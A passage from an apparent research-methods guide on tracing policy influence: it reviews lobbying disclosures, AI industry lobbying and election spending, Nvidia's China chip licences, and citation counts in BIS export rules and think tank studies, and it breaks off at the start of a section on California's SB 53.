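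That explanation is plausible, and Lake makes no claim about any group's influence. But the result doesn't show that industry lost, because the method records which themes an organization discussed, not which side it took. A company that wrote ten pages attacking compulsory audits could look much like one that wrote ten pages defending them. A law will also contain more about enforcement than a White Paper does, regardless of what organizations asked for. Lake argues that the pattern had already emerged in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the thesis compares only the White Paper and the final Act, so it can't show when the change happened.

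Narrower disputes are easier to assess. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined how two European AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, fought binding rules for general-purpose AI models. The final EU AI Act was weaker on these models than the European Parliament had wanted, but it did include binding duties. The companies therefore did better than they would have under Parliament's text, but worse than with no Act. Large American companies also wanted weaker rules, and the French and German governments had their own reasons to protect national AI companies, so the outcome alone cannot show how much Mistral and Aleph Alpha contributed.

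The score also depends on when the researcher stops measuring. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to simplify the Act, and *Deal over EU's AI omnibus package represents political victory for business* (Newman, 2026) described the deal as a chance for companies to shed rules they considered excessive. Some requests that businesses had lost by 2024 may count as successes in 2026. The reversion point has also changed, because the 2024 Act would have stayed in force if the 2026 negotiations had failed.

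## Reading lobbying and spending disclosures

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organizations that employ lobbyists, and the lobbying firms that organizations hire, to report to Congress every quarter. These reports show which companies are trying to influence a subject and roughly how much they spend. They contain little about what anyone asked for, so they are not much help in finding requests that companies leave out of their public comments, as Nvidia did over its sales to China. They contain almost nothing about expert organizations.

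### What a US lobbying report contains

According to the Government Accountability Office's audit *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), lobbyists report their client, the people who lobbied, codes for general subjects such as transportation, the houses of Congress and agencies they approached, and their income or expenses. They also describe the specific issues, with bill numbers where possible. They report income or expenses as a single total for the quarter, so a company that lobbied on taxes, visas and chip exports gives one figure for all three.

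Lobbyists don't have to name the officials they met, give dates, describe their arguments or state which side they took. If two companies list the same chip export bill, one may want Congress to pass it and the other to reject it, so an investigator has to learn their positions from other sources.

Many people who talk to officials never have to register as lobbyists. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid to make more than one lobbying contact and who spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. That is 13 days in a quarter with 65 working days, so a researcher who spends eight of them preparing for and holding meetings with White House staff is not a lobbyist. An organization that lobbies through its own staff does not have to register if it spends no more than $16,000 a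 quarter on lobbying.

Only communications with certain officials count as lobbying contacts. These officials include members of Congress and their staff, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, and political appointees in the agencies, but not most career civil servants. A company's engineers could therefore discuss the technical limits in an export control with career staff at BIS without making a lobbying contact.

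The reports that lobbyists file are fairly reliable. GAO checked a sample of 101 and estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of all reports. It also estimated that 22 percent may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's earlier government job. But the law doesn't require GAO to look for organizations that should have registered and didn't, so a reported total is more reliable than the absence of a report.

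### Why expert organizations barely appear

The Act exempts much of what expert organizations do. Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2018) explains that speeches, articles and testimony to a congressional committee are not lobbying contacts. Written answers to an official's request for specific information and comments replying to a Federal Register notice are not lobbying contacts either. Research can count towards the 20 percent if its purpose is to support lobbying meetings, but a think tank can usually show that it published a paper for a wider audience.

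Government contractors have a further exemption for communications that their contracts require. Under the Clerk's guidance, the exemption doesn't cover attempts to influence policy, though technical advice can be hard to distinguish from a policy suggestion.

These rules limit what the register can show about the claim that RAND shaped President Biden's AI order. White House staff are covered officials, and contacts with them about an executive order can count as lobbying. But if officials asked RAND for the information in writing, or no employee reached the 20 percent threshold, RAND would have had nothing to report. In either case, a register with no entry for RAND would be about as likely if RAND had written half the order as if it had written none of it (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

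Tax law gives charities another reason to limit their lobbying. A charity must not make lobbying a substantial part of its work, but it can choose a fixed spending limit instead of that rule. The fixed limit starts at 20 percent of the first $500,000 the charity spends in a year and reaches its maximum of $1 million at a budget of $17 million. Under this limit, a think tank with a budget of $100 million may spend only 1 percent of it on lobbying.

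These limits are less restrictive than they sound, because tax law counts only a charity's attempts to influence legislation as lobbying. Advice on an executive order or agency rule doesn't count, and neither does nonpartisan research that sets out the facts fully, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill. Charities that choose the fixed limit may also use the tax definition in their lobbying reports. Such a charity could press the Commerce Department every week for a stricter chip rule and lawfully leave those contacts out of its reports.

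Think tanks that want to lobby more can set up a separate advocacy organization, which may lobby without limit but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. The Center for American Progress has the Center for American Progress Action Fund, and the Heritage Foundation has Heritage Action for America. An investigator should search for both the think tank and its advocacy organization. Lobbying by university centres is harder to identify, because a university that lobbies files one report for the whole institution, and much of its lobbying is likely to concern research funding and student aid.

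Donors rarely appear in these reports. A registrant names an outside organization that paid for lobbying only if that organization gave more than $5,000 in a quarter and took an active part in planning or supervising the work. A foundation that gave a large sum but had no role in the work would not be listed.

### Foreign agents and the EU register

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires much more detail. People who do political work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, company or other foreign principal must register with the Justice Department. They must file their contracts and copies of the material they distribute, and report their payments and contacts with officials. If a think tank took a foreign ministry's money to promote that ministry's position, these filings might show which officials its staff met and what material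 they distributed.

Few expert organizations register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, because a think tank that accepts a foreign grant but decides for itself what to write generally doesn't have to. The Act also exempts purely academic work. A missing registration may mean that no foreign funder directed the research, or that one did and the think tank illegally failed to register.

The EU's Transparency Register is more useful for studying expert organizations because it has a separate category for think tanks and research institutes. Organizations that don't represent commercial interests give their total budget and name any donor that gave more than €10,000 and more than 10 percent of that budget. Companies estimate what they spend on influencing EU policy. Registration is formally voluntary, but European commissioners and their senior officials generally meet only registered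 organizations and publish lists of those meetings. These lists document access that would take a records request or a leak to find in Washington.

| Source | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US lobbying reports | Quarterly spending, subjects, bills, agencies | Positions, meetings, most expert organizations |
| US foreign-agent filings | Contracts, payments, materials, contacts with officials | Anyone a foreign principal funds but does not direct |
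| EU Transparency Register and meeting lists | Budgets, large donors, dates and subjects of senior meetings | Most of what people argued, and informal contacts |
| US election records | Donors to political committees, and spending on each candidate | Donors to nonprofits that need not name them |

### Money and outcomes

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues wrote the best-known study of whether the side with more money wins, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They interviewed randomly chosen Washington lobbyists and asked each about an issue they had been working on, which produced a sample of 98 issues, some obscure and some famous. They then identified the sides on each issue, measured their resources and followed the outcomes for four years.

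Differences in resources explained very little about who won. Part of the reason was that rich companies often had poorer groups as allies and other rich companies as opponents, so their money partly cancelled out. The biggest advantage was defending existing policy, and on about 60 percent of the issues nothing had changed after four years.

Lobbying may affect policy even when spending does not predict policy change. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy already reflects earlier contests, which wealthy interests may have won. Their study measured whether money helps to change policy from where it stands, so it could miss decades of accumulated advantage. Money will also appear to have no effect if two rivals each spend $10 million and each wins half the time, though either would probably lose more often if it stopped spending.

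Companies also lobby hardest when their interests are threatened. Suppose a company faces 100 safe issues, of which it would win 80 without lobbying, and 100 threatening ones, of which it would win 30. It lobbies only on the threatening issues, and this raises its wins from 30 to 45. In the records, it would have won 45 percent of the issues it lobbied on and 80 percent of the rest. Lobbying would look harmful even though it had won the company 15 extra issues.

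Studies of particular benefits tend to find larger returns. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, studied a 2004 law that briefly cut the tax on profits American companies brought home from abroad. They calculated that companies lobbying for it saved $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying. That figure probably greatly overstates lobbying's influence, because it attributes the whole tax cut to lobbying, and Congress might have passed some form of it anyway.

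Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, offers a more believable account. Kang modelled lobbying on one Congress's energy bills and found that spending had a very small effect on whether a policy became law. The average return was still above 130 percent because the policies were worth so much to the companies. This result depends on the model's assumptions, but it explains how lobbying can be a good investment even when spending is a poor predictor of outcomes.

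None of these studies measures the influence of research. An expert organization that reports no lobbying might have changed a decision with one well-timed paper, and a method that starts from reported spending would miss that influence.

### AI lobbying in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. That was 22 percent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. POGO put the companies' total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it spent in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

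These sums are a small share of federal lobbying spending. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, which compiles all the reports, puts the total at $5.33 billion in 2025. The three AI companies' third-quarter spending was about 0.6 percent of the quarterly average that year.

Totals from different sources may not be comparable even when they cover the same companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $3.17 million in the second quarter and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. POGO's figures imply that the three companies together spent about $6.1 million that quarter. Both sources can be right only if Anthropic accounted for nearly all of the $3.17 million, which is unlikely.

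Lobbying totals can count the same money twice. When a company hires an outside firm, the firm reports its fee, and the company is supposed to include that fee in its own total. LegiList counts only the larger of the two figures for each organization. Adding all the reported figures for 2025 would give $6.16 billion, about 15 percent too much. The safest comparison is between quarters for the same company, using only the company's own reports.

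Group totals need the same care. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found $20 million of first-quarter lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations. Comparing that with POGO's $7.5 million would wrongly suggest a collapse in spending, because the two totals cover different lists of organizations.

### Election spending in 2026

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. There are two main networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger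 safeguards.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cited a count of $79 million spent by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The two figures shouldn't be added, because much of the $79 million presumably came out of the $180 million. Some of the donated money also wasn't for elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, noted that Anthropic barred a nonprofit linked to Public First from using Anthropic's millions on elections.

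Records of money given to nonprofits are also incomplete. The tracker Citation Needed lists Build American AI, a nonprofit in the Leading the Future network. The nonprofit campaigns against stricter regulation and doesn't have to name its donors. Lobbying reports don't supply the missing records, because registered organizations and their lobbyists report only their own political contributions, and an investor who isn't a lobbyist, such as Andreessen, doesn't file these reports.

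Election spending and lobbying are comparable only as rough measures of effort. By POGO's count, the three companies spent about $18 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, while networks with many other donors spent $79 million on elections over the whole cycle. The election money went towards choosing lawmakers, most of whom will vote on many subjects besides AI.

Election results don't track spending in any simple way either. In June, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Bores lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not clearly a victory for Leading the Future. In November, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate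 for the Senate in South Carolina, who also lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, so public opinion probably hurt the industry's candidates.

Win rates can also overstate influence. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and that the biggest network was spending mostly in safe seats. A network that backs candidates who are sure to win can report a high win rate without changing any results.

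Campaign spending is useful in assessing expert organizations mainly because it can suggest other explanations for a policy outcome. If a new member of Congress introduces a think tank's bill, an investigator should check whether a network that wanted the same bill helped pay for the member's campaign.

### Nvidia's chips and China

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, to stay within the US limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 there too, which stopped sales. The administration reversed itself three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 in China.

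Lobbying reports would have been a poor guide to these decisions. Nvidia reported spending about $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024, while Meta spent more than $24 million. Yet Nvidia was able to undo a national security restriction within three months.

The reports also came too late. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House on 10 July 2025, and the company announced on 14 July that the government had promised it licences. Reports for April to June were due about a week later. A report covering the July meeting wasn't due until October, and Nvidia would have had to list Huang as a lobbyist in it only if he spent at least 20 percent of his time lobbying.

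Press reports and public remarks are better evidence. In August 2025 Trump told reporters that he had asked Nvidia for 20 percent of its H20 revenue from China and that Huang had bargained him down to 15. This is unusually direct evidence of access and shows that Huang affected the terms. It is less clear that he caused the reversal of the April restriction on H20 sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. Huang's access also hadn't prevented the restriction, which came within days of a dinner he attended at Trump's Florida club. Most likely, Huang made the case for selling and the trade talks gave Trump a reason to accept it.

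Expert organizations mostly opposed the chip sales. Twenty national security specialists and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, urged Lutnick in July 2025 to restore the H20 restriction. In December the Institute for Progress calculated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20. Neither argument stopped the sales. They may have made the conditions stricter, but the public record doesn't show that they did.

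Permission to sell did not lead to many sales at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Sales were low in large part because China's government had refused most deliveries, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

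The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. A lobbying report could show at most that Nvidia had contacted the Commerce Department, not what happened inside BIS afterwards.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If lobbying had raised the chance of approval by one percentage point, it would have added $24 million in expected revenue that quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent less than a third of that on lobbying in the same period. This matches Kang's finding on a larger scale and shows why a small lobbying budget is weak evidence that a company doesn't care about a decision or can't affect it.

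The policy became less favourable to Nvidia in November 2026. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Days later BIS issued an interim final rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. On 17 November Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped selling H200s to China, although it still had US permission.

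Expert organizations could point to earlier work that resembles the rule. In 2021, for example, CSET's Saif Khan listed controls on Chinese access to cloud computing among the government's options. But the House had already passed a bill on remote access. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) also describes a public dispute in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. An organization claiming credit would need to explain why a five-year-old idea became policy the week after Huang resigned.

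This change was not visible in the lobbying totals. The three companies' combined spending was rising, but they disagreed about chip sales to China, which Anthropic had publicly opposed, so the total couldn't show whether the lobbying favored or opposed those sales overall. The agency names can also mislead. Someone investigating an export control would start with companies that reported lobbying the Commerce Department. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS may have wanted to distance itself from an unpopular rule, but Bessent's public criticism makes the statement plausible.

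The next lobbying reports, due on 20 January 2027, will show which organizations lobbied the Treasury on export controls between October and December. An investigator could use them to decide whom to interview and which meeting records to request from the Treasury.

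## Counting citations of outside research in rules and government reports

Lobbying reports omit most of what expert organizations do, but many government documents have footnotes, and an official who cites a study has at least come across it. A citation is evidence of use, one of the five kinds of evidence. Its value as evidence depends on what the official did with the study, which a citation count doesn't show.

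### From footnotes to a count

The investigator should choose which documents to search before knowing what they cite. To check whether a think tank's work on chips reached Congress, the investigator might search every committee report on semiconductors from 2019 to 2024. Think tanks tend to collect only the documents that mention them, so nobody can tell how many others don't. It also matters who wrote each passage, because the printed record of a hearing includes the witnesses' written testimony, and a witness from a think tank will often cite the think tank's own reports.

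Extracting the references is tedious but mostly simple. The exceptions are phrases such as "open source reporting", which refer to outside work without identifying it. The investigator records these as "source unknown", then classifies each reference by its function.

| Function | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Source of a fact | In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a forecast about China's nuclear arsenal from a US intelligence assessment | Officials relied on the document for that fact, though another might have served |
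| Support for a choice already made | Officials set a limit on chip speed, then look for a study that favours it | Almost nothing about influence |
| Reply to a commenter | In 2023 a commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that, according to research, China's military mainly used older chips, and BIS answered that its most advanced weapons needed better ones | Officials considered the argument, and here they rejected it |
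| Background | A report opens with a general survey of what AI can do | Officials knew of the work |

Published text seldom separates a source of fact from support for a choice already made. Without dated drafts, it is more honest to mark many references "unclear" than to guess. Two people should also classify the references separately and compare results. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

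κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders agree on 85 percent of references and would have agreed on 40 percent by chance, kappa is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. A much lower kappa would mean the categories are too vague to support any conclusion.

The count also needs a baseline. Suppose the committee reports cite think tanks 150 times, and 12 of those citations, or 8 percent, are to one organization. If that organization published 10 percent of all think tank papers on chips, officials cited its work slightly less than average. Another baseline is how often the same agency cites any outside research, which matters most for export controls.

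### How Overton collects documents, and what it misses

Counting by hand works for a few hundred documents. Larger studies often use Overton, a database of documents written mainly for or by policymakers. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) describes Overton as of September 2021, when it held about 4.5 million documents from 187 countries and more than 1,500 sources. Overton extracts the scientific references from each document and matches them to DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to articles. It also uses machine learning to sort documents into subject categories designed for news stories.

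Overton includes only the published documents it has chosen to collect, so emails, briefings and classified papers are missing. The federal sources in Kim and colleagues' data include the Commerce Department and the Federal Register, where BIS publishes its rules, but not the Defense, State, Treasury or Energy Departments, all of which took part in the debate over chip controls. Citation counts can also miss scientific papers without a DOI and vague references to "research".

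Overton also keeps adding documents, which may by itself raise an organization's citation count. To test whether this growth explained one of their trends, Kim and colleagues left out every citation that involved a newly added organization, and the trend hardly changed.

Sorting the sources by type causes further problems. The data list the Education Commission of the States as both a think tank and a federal body. The National Academy of Medicine, which gives independent expert advice, counts as part of the government. The definition of a think tank excludes universities, yet the list includes Harvard's Belfer Center and leaves out Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Anyone using this list to study the chip controls would miss the outside organization people most often credit with them.

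### Two million policy documents

Kim and colleagues studied the American documents in Overton from January 1998 to September 2021. These total a little over 1.8 million, which they round to 2 million, and come from 231 think tanks and 105 federal, state and city bodies. They also report nearly 1 million scientific citations, but that figure seems to count distinct publications, since their methods section describes 2.2 million citations of just over 1 million publications, 94 percent of which they could match to a second database.

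One study examined 81,163 policy documents that government bodies had cited. It classed a document as "science-based" if it cited at least one scientific publication, and about 40 percent did. The documents that cited no science usually came from other government bodies. The science-based documents came most often from think tanks, followed by government bodies and then intergovernmental organizations such as the World Bank. Of the science-based documents cited in Congress, close to 58 percent came from think tanks. Think tanks led in 13 of 17 policy areas but in only 8 of 22 fields of research, though those 8 accounted for about 56 percent of the citations.

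The finding is solid for those three types of source, but the comparison left out universities, companies and trade associations. "Think tank" is also a broad category. It includes the consulting firm Accenture, the Gates Foundation, the conservation group WWF, and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research under government contract. It also includes the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates papers by university economists before journals publish them. A government report that cites one of those papers counts as citing a think tank, so part of the result may reflect the government's use of academic economics. The test for "science-based" is also easy to pass, because a 200-page report needs to cite only one journal article.

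Kim and colleagues then asked whether congressional committees, which produced about 40 percent of the government documents, preferred think tanks that shared the majority's politics. In years when Democrats controlled the House, the odds that a committee document cited a left-leaning think tank were about 1.5 times as high as under Republicans, and the odds that it cited a right-leaning one were about a fifth lower. In the Senate, the odds for left-leaning think tanks were about 1.4 times as high under Democrats. The estimated odds for right-leaning think tanks were also higher under Democrats, but the difference was not clear. The paper describes a partisan pattern in both chambers, but for right-leaning think tanks only the House results support it.

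Judging by the size of the model's errors, only 3 or 4 percent of House committee documents cite any left-leaning think tank, so raising the odds by half adds only one or two documents in every hundred. Citations still partly reflect which party is in charge, so an investigator should compare a think tank's count with those of others that share its politics, as with success rates.

The paper also examines 51,704 citations between think tanks. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning think tanks cited one another a little more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. The separation grew over two decades, mainly because left-leaning think tanks increasingly cited one another. It was weaker when the citing and cited documents both cited science, and weaker still when other researchers had cited that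 science heavily. In those cases, think tanks on both sides more often cited organizations that Kim and colleagues class as non-ideological, such as RAND, but did not cite their opponents more often. The researchers call this only an association, since less divisive subjects may attract more science.

The contrast between left and right depends on how Kim and colleagues labeled the organizations. They used positions on bills, membership in a network of conservative state think tanks, and keywords in mission statements. They report a kappa of about 0.86 for the keywords, which indicates high agreement between coders, but readers could still dispute the labels. The American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, which many people would call conservative, count as non-ideological, while the Brookings Institution counts as left-leaning. The data therefore count a right-leaning think tank's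 citation of the American Enterprise Institute as a citation outside its own camp, which would make the right look less insular than it is.

### Whether centrality is influence

Kim and colleagues also measure each think tank's "influence" by its position in this network of citations. They use two measures. Indegree is the number of citations a think tank receives from other think tanks. Eigenvector centrality also gives more weight to citations from think tanks that are themselves central:

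xᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ wⱼᵢ xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the score of think tank *i*, wⱼᵢ is the number of times think tank *j* cites it, and λ is a constant that keeps the scores consistent with one another. A citation from a much-cited institute like RAND therefore raises a think tank's score more than a citation from an obscure one. On both measures, think tanks that cited science in a larger share of their documents tended to be more central, whatever their politics.

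Centrality is a flawed measure of influence on government decisions because the network doesn't include governments. A think tank could score highly because its peers admire it, even if officials ignore it. An organization with a low score could also have a lot of influence. The CSET researchers who moved to the White House in 2021 worked directly on the chip controls, but an organization's score would be the same whether or not its staff had joined the government.

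Even among think tanks, the measure tracks how much an organization's work is used, not whether it made a difference. If an institute had never published a widely cited estimate, others might have cited a similar one from elsewhere. Kim and colleagues control for an organization's revenue and number of publications, and both are associated with higher centrality, so a well-funded institute may become central partly because it is large.

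They acknowledge most of this in a footnote, saying that the measure covers only the visible structure of policy knowledge and leaves out staff moves, lobbying and private briefings. They also use a better word there, "prominence". Prominence could still lead to influence through what Weiss called enlightenment. The data could be used to partly test this by checking whether think tanks that were central in one period received more government citations in the next, after allowing for size and politics.

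### What BIS cited

Kim and colleagues' data end a year before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of its three main rules on AI chips, so an investigator has to read the rules themselves. The three are the October 2022 rule, its October 2023 revision, and the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. The table leaves out laws, executive orders and BIS's own earlier rules.

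| Part of the rule | Documents BIS cited | Advisers BIS named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: background and overview | The intelligence agencies' 2021 threat assessment | None |
| October 2023: introduction, replies to comments and reasons for expanding the controls | The 2023 threat assessment, and "open source reporting" that BIS did not identify | Its own technical advisory committees |
| January 2025: opening account of AI's risks and benefits | The 2024 threat assessment, and a Homeland Security report of April 2024 | "Experts from across the U.S. government", not named individually |

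In these passages BIS cited no think tank, university centre or expert commission. It most often cited the annual threat assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

How these citations are used is as informative as how many there are. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) quoted two passages from the threat assessment, on the growth of China's nuclear arsenal and on its missile force. Neither passage mentions chips. BIS supplied the link between advanced chips and weapons, partly by referring to its 2015 decision to restrict Chinese supercomputer centres. It gave no source for the rule's performance limits, which an organization claiming credit would most want to explain.

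The 2023 revision contains more traces of outside advice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered 43 public comments, divided into 78 topics, but attributed nearly all of them to "a commenter". Several could have come from expert organizations. One commenter warned that Chinese users could get around the controls by renting computing power abroad. BIS replied that it shared the concern and asked the public for ideas. CSET's Saif Khan had listed cloud controls as an option in 2021, but a company or a trade lawyer could have raised the same point.

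Finding out who raised each topic is fairly easy. BIS asked people who commented through the government's website to name their files after the person or organization submitting them, and it posts the public versions there. An investigator can match each topic to a submission, then check whether BIS accepted the argument. For example, BIS agreed to simplify how exporters calculate a chip's performance and to add warning signs that exporters should look for. These are good cases of commenters changing a rule, though mostly on technical points.

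The most important change in 2023 is harder to trace to a source. BIS had learned that some chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as restricted ones. It added a limit on performance density so that buyers couldn't combine many smaller chips to the same effect. BIS credited open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence agencies with revealing the problems it was addressing, but didn't say which source had revealed which problem. A think tank that had pointed out the weakness in early 2023 might have been decisive, or it might have told officials what they already knew.

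### Why silence proves little

Export control law exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before issuing it. BIS also treated the 2022 rule as a military or foreign affairs matter, which kept it out of the White House review of significant rules. That review normally requires a cost-benefit analysis, in which agencies that regulate pollution or medicines cite a good deal of research. This reason applies less to the Diffusion rule, which its Federal Register entry marks as significant (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

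Secrecy also limits what BIS can cite. Officials can quote only the public threat assessment from the intelligence record, and the law requires BIS to withhold some of the information companies give it. BIS probably also sees little benefit in citing a think tank. BIS's authority rests on the government's own judgement of national security, and a named study would give opponents something to attack.

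Rules can omit outside advice that an agency received. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) disclosed that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, one of its channels to industry, before issuing the 2022 rule, but the rule's background and overview don't mention this. If BIS could leave out its own official advisers, the absence of a CSET paper from a rule is very weak evidence that the paper had no influence.

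The reasoning used in process tracing gives a rough estimate of how much a missing citation weakens a claim of influence. Suppose an investigator starts by giving the claim a probability of 0.25. If BIS would omit the research 95 percent of the time when it had mattered and 99 percent of the time when it hadn't, finding no citation lowers the probability only to 0.24. For an agency that cites research freely, the two figures might be 40 and 90 percent, and finding no citation would lower the probability to 0.13. These numbers are illustrative, but an investigator could get better ones by counting outside references in a sample of BIS's other rules and in rules from a civilian agency.

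### The AI Diffusion rule

The Diffusion rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Earlier rules had mainly targeted China and countries through which chips might reach it, but this one set conditions for supplying advanced chips to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that countries received allocations, measured in total processing performance, and that licensed exports counted against those allocations.

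Companies could avoid the country limits by becoming approved data centre operators. A "universal" approval was open to companies based in the United States and a list of close allies. A "national" approval was open to companies based almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It gave each company a separate allocation for each country. Operators had to meet standards for cybersecurity, personnel and ownership. BIS also began to control exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more.

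Parts of the BIS policy resemble earlier expert advice. The security rules for large clusters and for models trained with more than 10^26 operations resemble the 2023 recommendations of RAND's Jeff Alstott. The allocations resemble Khan and Flynn's idea of using control over chip supply to decide who gets chips. Khan and Flynn were writing about Chinese commercial buyers, whereas BIS applied a version of their idea to other countries and continued to deny chips to China.

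The Diffusion rule's resemblance to RAND's advice is weaker evidence of influence than it would have been in 2023, because by 2025 the 10^26 threshold had been in Biden's AI order for more than a year and officials could have taken it from there. Whoever shaped the order may have shaped the rule through it, which is a reason to trace a number back through earlier government documents before crediting anyone with its latest use.

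The rule's opening cites a Homeland Security report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Biden's order had instructed the department to write the report and to consult experts from AI companies, universities and independent testing organizations. An outside organization could therefore also have affected the case for the rule without BIS citing that organization. The investigator should count the references in the reports that a rule cites too, although each further step away from the rule makes it harder to say what difference the original research made.

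Companies did not have to comply with most of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion until 15 May 2025, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Federal Register entry from the Bureau of Industry and Security now lists the follow-up action under the title "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". A count that treats every rule alike would give a citation in this rule the same weight as one in a rule that companies have followed for years, so the investigator should record what happened to each document after publication.

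The entry also shows 67 public comments, which are a good place to look for organizations that wanted the rule withdrawn. However, comments were due on the compliance date, and any that arrived after 13 May came too late to influence the announcement.

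## Following recommendations from an expert report into a law

The officials who wrote the US chip controls named almost none of their outside advisers, but legislative staff in California quoted an expert report at length in their analysis of SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for the report after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. An investigator can compare the report with dated versions of SB 53 to see which recommendations ended up in the law.

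### Comparing a report with successive drafts

The first step is to break the report into recommendations that lawmakers could accept or reject. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles. The first, that policy should balance AI's benefits against its material risks, is too general to test because almost any law could claim to follow it. Later advice is specific enough to test, such as requiring AI companies to report serious incidents while letting users report them voluntarily.

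The investigator then looks for each recommendation in earlier bills, other states' bills, foreign laws and companies' own policies, and marks the distinctive ones. Common proposals stay in the comparison too, because lawmakers may cut them later and the investigator will need to explain why.

The investigator next goes through the bill's dated versions and records what lawmakers added, cut and reworded in each, and which outside documents had appeared by that version's date. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the bill's introduction on 7 January 2025 and amendments on 27 February, 27 March, 23 May, 8 July, 17 July, 2 September and 5 September.

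Summaries can be out of date, so they are a poor substitute for a bill's text. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), dated 12 September, reprinted a letter from supporters who praised the bill for letting the Attorney General receive incident reports and redefine which companies the law covered. Lawmakers had removed both powers a week earlier.

### What text-matching software finds

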